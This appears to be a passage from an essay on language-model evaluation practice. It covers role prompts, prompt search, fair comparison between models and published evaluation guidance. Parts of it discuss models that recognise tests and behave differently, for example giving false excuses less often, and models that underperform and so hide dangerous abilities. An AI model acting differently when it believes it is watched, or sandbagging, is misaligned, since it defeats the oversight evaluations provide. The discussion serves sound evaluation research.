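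The rewriting seems to have changed the task as well as the style, which makes this explanation doubtful. One original prompt cast the model as an employee who had missed a deadline and wanted to avoid blame. When the manager asked why, Claude, in character, made an excuse about technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user who had missed a deadline asked what to tell the manager, and Claude advised honesty. An actor who delivers a dishonest line isn't lying, and acting is a different task from giving advice. The models might have changed their answers in the same way even if they couldn't tell whether either prompt was a test.

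The rewrites also made the prompts look only modestly more realistic. The share that the classifier counted as resembling ordinary use rose from 14.8 to 26.4 percent, so it still classed most of the rewritten prompts as looking like tests. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a reason to think the true effect is larger, but it is also a reason to suspect that something else, such as the change from acting to advising, produced much of the effect they found. The experiment is good evidence that rephrasing a scenario can greatly alter a measure of honesty, but it only weakly supports the claim that awareness of being tested is the cause.

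*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also raises this concern, about tests of whether models would sabotage research. If a model recognises a test and acts on that, its behaviour may not show how it would act in real use. The study separates awareness that comes from the task from awareness that comes from the test environment. An unusual task may make a model suspect a test wherever it meets the task, so the test is still representative if the model would meet the same task in real use. A cue that exists only in the test environment is more harmful because it makes the test differ from real use.

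An announcement such as "You are a student taking a test" is normally a cue of this harmful kind, because users rarely include it. This matters little for a score meant to show the most a model can do, because recognising a test can't give a model answers it has no way of working out. But when an evaluator wants to measure a model's usual conduct, the announcement may change that conduct, much as a sign warning of a speed camera would spoil a survey of how fast people usually drive.

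A larger test wouldn't solve this. Suppose a model gives false excuses in 10 percent of ordinary conversations but in only 2 percent of those that begin with an announcement. An evaluator who ran 100,000 announced conversations would get a very precise estimate of 2 percent, but the rate in ordinary use would be five times higher. The estimate could also be too high, as it would have been if Xiong and colleagues were right about the cause of their results.

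Recognising a test could also affect a model's knowledge scores. If it made the model do worse than it could, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model lacked a dangerous ability. A low score would therefore be weaker evidence that the ability was absent, though a high score would still be good evidence that the model had it.

An evaluator can use the same replies to measure both a model's knowledge and its conduct, such as how often it admits that it doesn't know an answer. The model that knew 60 of 100 answers admitted its ignorance on the other 40 with the bare prompt and guessed at all of them with the student framing. Its score corrected for guessing is 60 either way, so the framing doesn't distort the estimate of what it knows. But the framing reduces how often it admits ignorance from 40 out of 40 to zero.

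## Fair comparison between models and the rules evaluators have written

Developers who announce a new model usually compare its scores with those of rival models. If they use the student framing, they have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt or give each the prompt that suits it best.

### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

Using one prompt for every model takes little work, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of trying harder for one of them. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the researchers behind HELM used simple, generic prompts partly to steer development "towards generic language interfaces" that don't need "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that does well only when told it is a student deserves the lower score it gets otherwise, because most users won't tell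 it that.

But identical words can still favour one model. *The language of prompting* (2023) tested prompts on six datasets and found that they generally transferred poorly between models, and between datasets even with the same model. Complicated sentences and rare synonyms often did better than simple wording. The models it tested are old now, but the result is a reason to doubt that a prompt is neutral just because it is plain or worked well on an earlier test.

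Finding the best prompt for each model avoids this problem but favors the model tested with more prompts. Suppose two models are equally good, and a company tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on its rival's. On a 200-question test, picking the best of 20 equally good prompts can add three to six points by luck alone, as calculated earlier, so the company's model would probably seem to be ahead. If the company tried 20 prompts on each model, both scores would be too high by about the same amount, so the comparison would be roughly fair. The company would still need to run the chosen prompts on new questions to get accurate scores.

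Equal effort is also hard to define. The company's engineers might write twenty prompts for each model, but they may have learned to write prompts by working with their own model every day. An evaluator could instead equalise the hours spent, the money spent, or the amount of text each model may produce, but these rules could give different results.

Model A from the earlier example scores 70 percent with the bare prompt and 73 with the student sentence, while model B scores 72 with both. The leader depends on the rule:

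| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt for both | 70 | 72 | B |
| Student framing for both | 73 | 72 | A |
| Better of the two prompts for each | 73 | 72 | A |
| Average of the two prompts | 71.5 | 72 | B |

The third rule suits a claim about what the models can achieve, and the fourth suits a buyer who can't predict how people will word their questions. An evaluator who gave the student sentence only to A would get the same numbers as under the third rule, but only because B happens not to benefit from the sentence. The evaluator would have to test B with and without it to know that.

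### The Gemini Ultra comparison

The best-known argument about unequal prompting began in December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini Ultra model. Google's headline comparison gave Gemini 90.0 percent on MMLU and OpenAI's GPT-4 86.4 percent. For its score, Gemini had written 32 solutions to each question and given the majority answer when enough of them agreed. GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five solved examples. Google also published the scores that a like-for-like comparison needs:

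| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 written solutions | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points when both models used the simpler method, and Gemini led by the same margin when both used the more elaborate one. Either comparison would have been fair if Google had named the method. The headline instead compared Gemini's score with the more elaborate method to GPT-4's score with the simpler one, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points.

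The episode shows that the same extra help can raise one model's score by six points and another's by one. Readers could see this because Google had published all four numbers. The episode doesn't show how large an effect a role has, because drawing 32 solutions is a far bigger intervention than adding a sentence about a student.

### An experiment with equal search budgets

Aali and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompt matters when every model gets the same treatment. They compared HELM's usual prompt, which contains no solved examples and doesn't ask for reasoning, with four alternatives. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, three of them general (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and four medical.

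The mildest alternative kept HELM's instruction but put it into the template of DSPy, a program for building prompts. Another used the same template and added an instruction to reason step by step. The last two searched for a good prompt automatically. BFRS ran the model on training questions, saved high-scoring replies as solved examples, tried 16 random sets of up to three examples, and kept the best set. MIPROv2 also used a language model to write new instructions and tried 13 combinations of instructions and examples. Neither program had access to the test questions.

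These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy template | Step by step | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
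| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

On average, each model's best method beat HELM's prompt by 6 points. The gain was smallest for o3-mini, a reasoning model (2.3 points), and largest for the small Qwen3 model (12.6 points). Aali and colleagues picked each model's best method by its test score, so luck probably contributed a little to these gains.

Most of the gain came without tailoring the prompt to each model. Giving every model the same step-by-step prompt raised the average from 60.5 to 66.2 percent, and letting each model use its own best method would raise it only to about 66.6. On this evidence, an evaluator who wants to avoid under-elicitation should first look for a better prompt to use with every model.

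Using each model's best prompt instead of HELM's changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks, though some of these changes may be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude 77.1 to 76.3 percent with HELM's prompt, while Claude led 80.6 to 78.4 with the best prompts. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so either lead could be luck. The change on GSM8K, where GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead, is more convincing. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations based on patients' notes, o3-mini went from 13 points ahead of Claude to 0.6 points behind, which is effectively a tie.

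All three reversals also occur when every model gets the same step-by-step prompt, so switching from one fixed prompt to another can change the models' ranking even without per-model tuning. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models finish in the same order with every method. The choice of prompt therefore matters more to a buyer who needs a model for one kind of task than to one who looks only at the overall average.

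The experiment didn't test a student role. The closest comparison is the move from HELM's prompt to the DSPy template, which changed the wording and layout without asking for reasoning. It raised the average by less than a point, but Llama 3.3 rose from 40.4 to 55.8 percent on GPQA, and Gemini fell from 84.0 to 77.3 percent on GSM8K. The template is unlikely to have given Llama new scientific knowledge, so it may have changed how Llama laid out its answers or how the scoring program read them. The student sentence could likewise have a small average effect and still change some models' scores substantially on some tests.

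The wording seemed to matter less once the prompt asked for reasoning. On MedCalc-Bench, Qwen3 averaged 8.7 percent across three prompts without reasoning, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. It averaged 21.7 percent across three prompts with reasoning, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller differences. These results cover only one benchmark and two models, but they are consistent with the small effects of role prompts on recent models, most of which reason without being asked.

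### When the search itself favours a model

Automatic search can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 scored 68.5 percent with the step-by-step prompt but 56.5 percent with the prompt MIPROv2 chose. MIPROv2 had just 35 validation questions for comparing prompts on that benchmark. A score near 65 percent on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, which is larger than most differences between reasonable prompts. Aali and colleagues also ran each search only once, so another run might have found a better prompt.

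Another search program, GEPA, found GPT-4o's best prompt on MMLU-Pro, with a score of 73.2 percent. But Qwen3 scored 55.1 percent with GEPA and 68.6 percent with BFRS. A search program can suit one model better than another, just as a fixed prompt can, so giving every model the same program and budget doesn't make the comparison neutral. It does make the procedure public and repeatable, and it prevents a company from quietly giving its own model a larger budget.

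Aali and colleagues report that their most expensive prompt search cost less than $10, so a company can hardly argue that it couldn't afford to search for the best prompt for a rival's model. Longer prompts cost more to use afterwards, and the two search methods added more than 1,700 tokens to each question on average, while the step-by-step template added 164.

Aali and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards report scores under several prompts. They warn that their findings could encourage companies to optimise prompts for leaderboards unless evaluators standardise the set of prompts, report how much they searched for prompts, or summarise performance across prompts. An evaluator could follow this advice by giving every model the same several prompts, including the student framing, and publishing all the scores. Averaging the scores would keep any one wording from deciding the result,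 though someone would still have to choose the prompts.

### Guidance for finding the most a model can do

Several public bodies have published advice on such choices. None of the recommendations described here mentions telling a model that it is a student, so applying them to that practice requires inference.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and worries mostly about scores that are too low. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. The institute asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid data leakage (letting test material influence development), and try every prompt technique that could improve performance.

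Under this protocol, researchers should probably try the student sentence, because a malicious user could type it as easily as an evaluator. The institute also wants to relate a model's abilities to the skills and resources of different attackers, and typing the sentence takes no skill or money. The baseline requirement suggests that researchers should report scores both with and without the sentence.

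The institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The rule is therefore for internal records and is not a commitment to give the public a full account. If the student sentence made no difference, the record should include that.

The protocol sets no common search budget for different models. That makes sense for its purpose, because whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack doesn't depend on how hard the evaluator worked on a rival model. But the scores would be a poor basis for ranking models if researchers had spent two months on one and two days on another.

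Exhausting prompt techniques could take forever, so an evaluator has to decide which failures are worth fixing. One approach, used for AI agents, sorts failures by how easily they can be fixed:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a general fix removes them from nearly every task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may assume that a person will finish the job.
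- Real failures have no obvious fix. A model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for instance.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps with some tasks and hurts with others. A model told to check every step may run out of time on a long task.

Evaluators who follow this approach can repair a spurious failure even during the final test, because the repair doesn't depend on the test's content. They try to fix real failures using only the development set, and any that remain in the test count against the model. They can treat a trade-off as either kind of failure, as long as they are consistent.

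The student sentence could correct a spurious failure, such as replying with a paragraph when the marking program expects a letter, but not a real one, such as not knowing that a count from 30 to 90 includes both ends. If the sentence helps with arithmetic but makes the model avoid answering "cannot be determined" on logic puzzles, the evaluator should use development items to decide whether to include it.

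This sorting can inflate scores if evaluators look for spurious failures and ignore spurious successes. A marking program that gives credit for a wrong answer needs correcting as much as one that rejects a right answer. In a comparison between companies, each company has a motive to excuse its own model's failures, so an outsider should check which ones it excused.

### Guidance that depends on the purpose

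US guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and it asked readers which were already established and which were only emerging. The center has since changed its name to CAISSI, which NIST uses in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

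The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and is more detailed. Government bodies that test AI, from nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The Network's members include the United States and the United Kingdom. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document on 23 July as the Network's first guidance of this kind.

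The Network tells evaluators to decide what they are evaluating, and why, before they develop or run a test. It then takes three design principles from the NIST draft. Comparability means results should allow meaningful comparison between models, versions or dates. External validity means the test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. Cost control means balancing thoroughness against money and time.

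The Network says evaluators should always mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but its advice on prompts depends on what they want to find out. If they want to know whether a prompt works better for one model than for another, they should hold it constant. If they want to know what a model is capable of, they may need a different prompt for each model, because a prompt that works badly for a model "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately".

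This supports the view that whether the student framing is legitimate depends on the claim being made. An evaluator who wants to measure the best a model can do could treat the sentence as one of the prompt changes the Network permits, which include rewording instructions to make them less ambiguous. For a claim about ordinary use, an evaluator following the advice to imitate real conditions would leave the sentence out, unless the product itself includes it, as the exam-practice app does.

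The advice leaves a gap for claims about both capability and which model is better. The Network allows a separate prompt for each model but doesn't ask evaluators to spend equal effort finding each one. A company could follow all of the advice on prompts and still spend far longer searching for a prompt for its own model. Evaluators who want a fair ranking should add a rule, such as trying the same number of prompts on each model.

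The table compares the two most specific sets of advice. The last row contains inferences.

| | AI Security Institute | The Network |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Exhaust techniques that could help | Constant or tailored, depending on the purpose |
| Equal effort | No common search budget | Same marking for all, but no common search budget |
| Held-out items | Avoid data leakage | Three separate sets of items |
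| Disclosure | Share positive and negative results with colleagues | Record every change, its reason and its effect |
| Student framing | Try it and compare it with a baseline | Use it if it fits a purpose stated beforehand |

### The cost of holding questions back

According to the Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score. To prevent this, evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, typically 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompt, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the reported result.

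On a small test, that leaves too few questions to detect the effect of a role. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and a quarter of them is about 50. If two prompts disagree on 6 percent of questions, as assumed earlier, they would disagree on only about three of those 50. Even if the student framing gave the right answer on all three, that could easily be chance. The table gives the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect:

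| Test | Questions for the final score | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, all questions | 198 | 4.8 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, one quarter held out | 50 | None |
| MMLU, one quarter held out | 3,520 | 1.2 points |
| MMLU, all but 1,000 held out | 13,080 | 0.6 points |

The percentages are only a rule of thumb. The Network points out that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share of the test, so an evaluator with a very large test doesn't need to use most of it for tuning. The last row of the table shows the benefit.

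An evaluator who writes the student sentence in advance and tries no alternatives doesn't need a tuning set, so every question can go towards the final comparison. This is probably the better plan for a test as small as GPQA-Diamond. The evaluator gives up the chance of finding a better prompt, but 150 tuning questions wouldn't reliably distinguish prompts that differ by a point or two.

The Network also advises evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses, and to discuss how it might affect the result. If the prompt includes the student sentence, a model that mentions the exam may only be repeating the prompt. Its remarks under the bare prompt would show whether it notices the test without being told, although a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

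The document excludes tests of how models tend to behave and doesn't cover how to interpret results. So it gives an evaluator good advice on how to get a score of 73 percent with the student framing, but it doesn't settle whether the extra three points represent knowledge of the subject.

### What to report for one evaluation

Developers, leaderboards and researchers often publish scores in incompatible formats and leave out details that readers need to interpret them. The Network wants evaluators to record the settings they tried, those they discarded and why they chose the final one. It also considers preregistration (agreeing on the objectives and methods before collecting results) best practice. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations.

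A short entry can give the essential information about the student framing. Suppose an evaluator has 4,000 four-option questions, uses 1,000 to compare five prompts, and keeps the other 3,000 for the result.

| Item to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can reach about this score with no help on the subject matter |
| Exact prompt | "You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test. Reply with one letter." The question and options follow. |
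| Comparison prompt | "Reply with one letter." The question and options follow. |
| When the evaluator fixed both prompts | 3 March, before running any of the 3,000 final questions |
| Prompts tried | Five, all on the separate 1,000 questions, with scores from 69.8 to 73.4 percent |
| Score with the framing | 2,190 of 3,000 (73.0 percent) |
| Score without the framing | 2,100 of 3,000 (70.0 percent) |
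| Difference | 3.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 3.9) |
| Changed results | 135 questions right only with the framing, 45 right only without it |
| Unanswered questions | None with either prompt |
| Other models | The same five prompts and the same 1,000 questions for each |
| Full record | All five prompts, their scores and every reply, published with the result |

Both prompts ask for one letter, so that request can't explain the difference in scores. Readers can check the confidence interval using the counts of changed results, but not from the two percentages alone. The counts also show that the framing made the model do worse on 45 questions, which readers can't see from the overall three-point gain. If the evaluator had tried the five prompts on the 3,000 final questions instead, the entry would have to say so.
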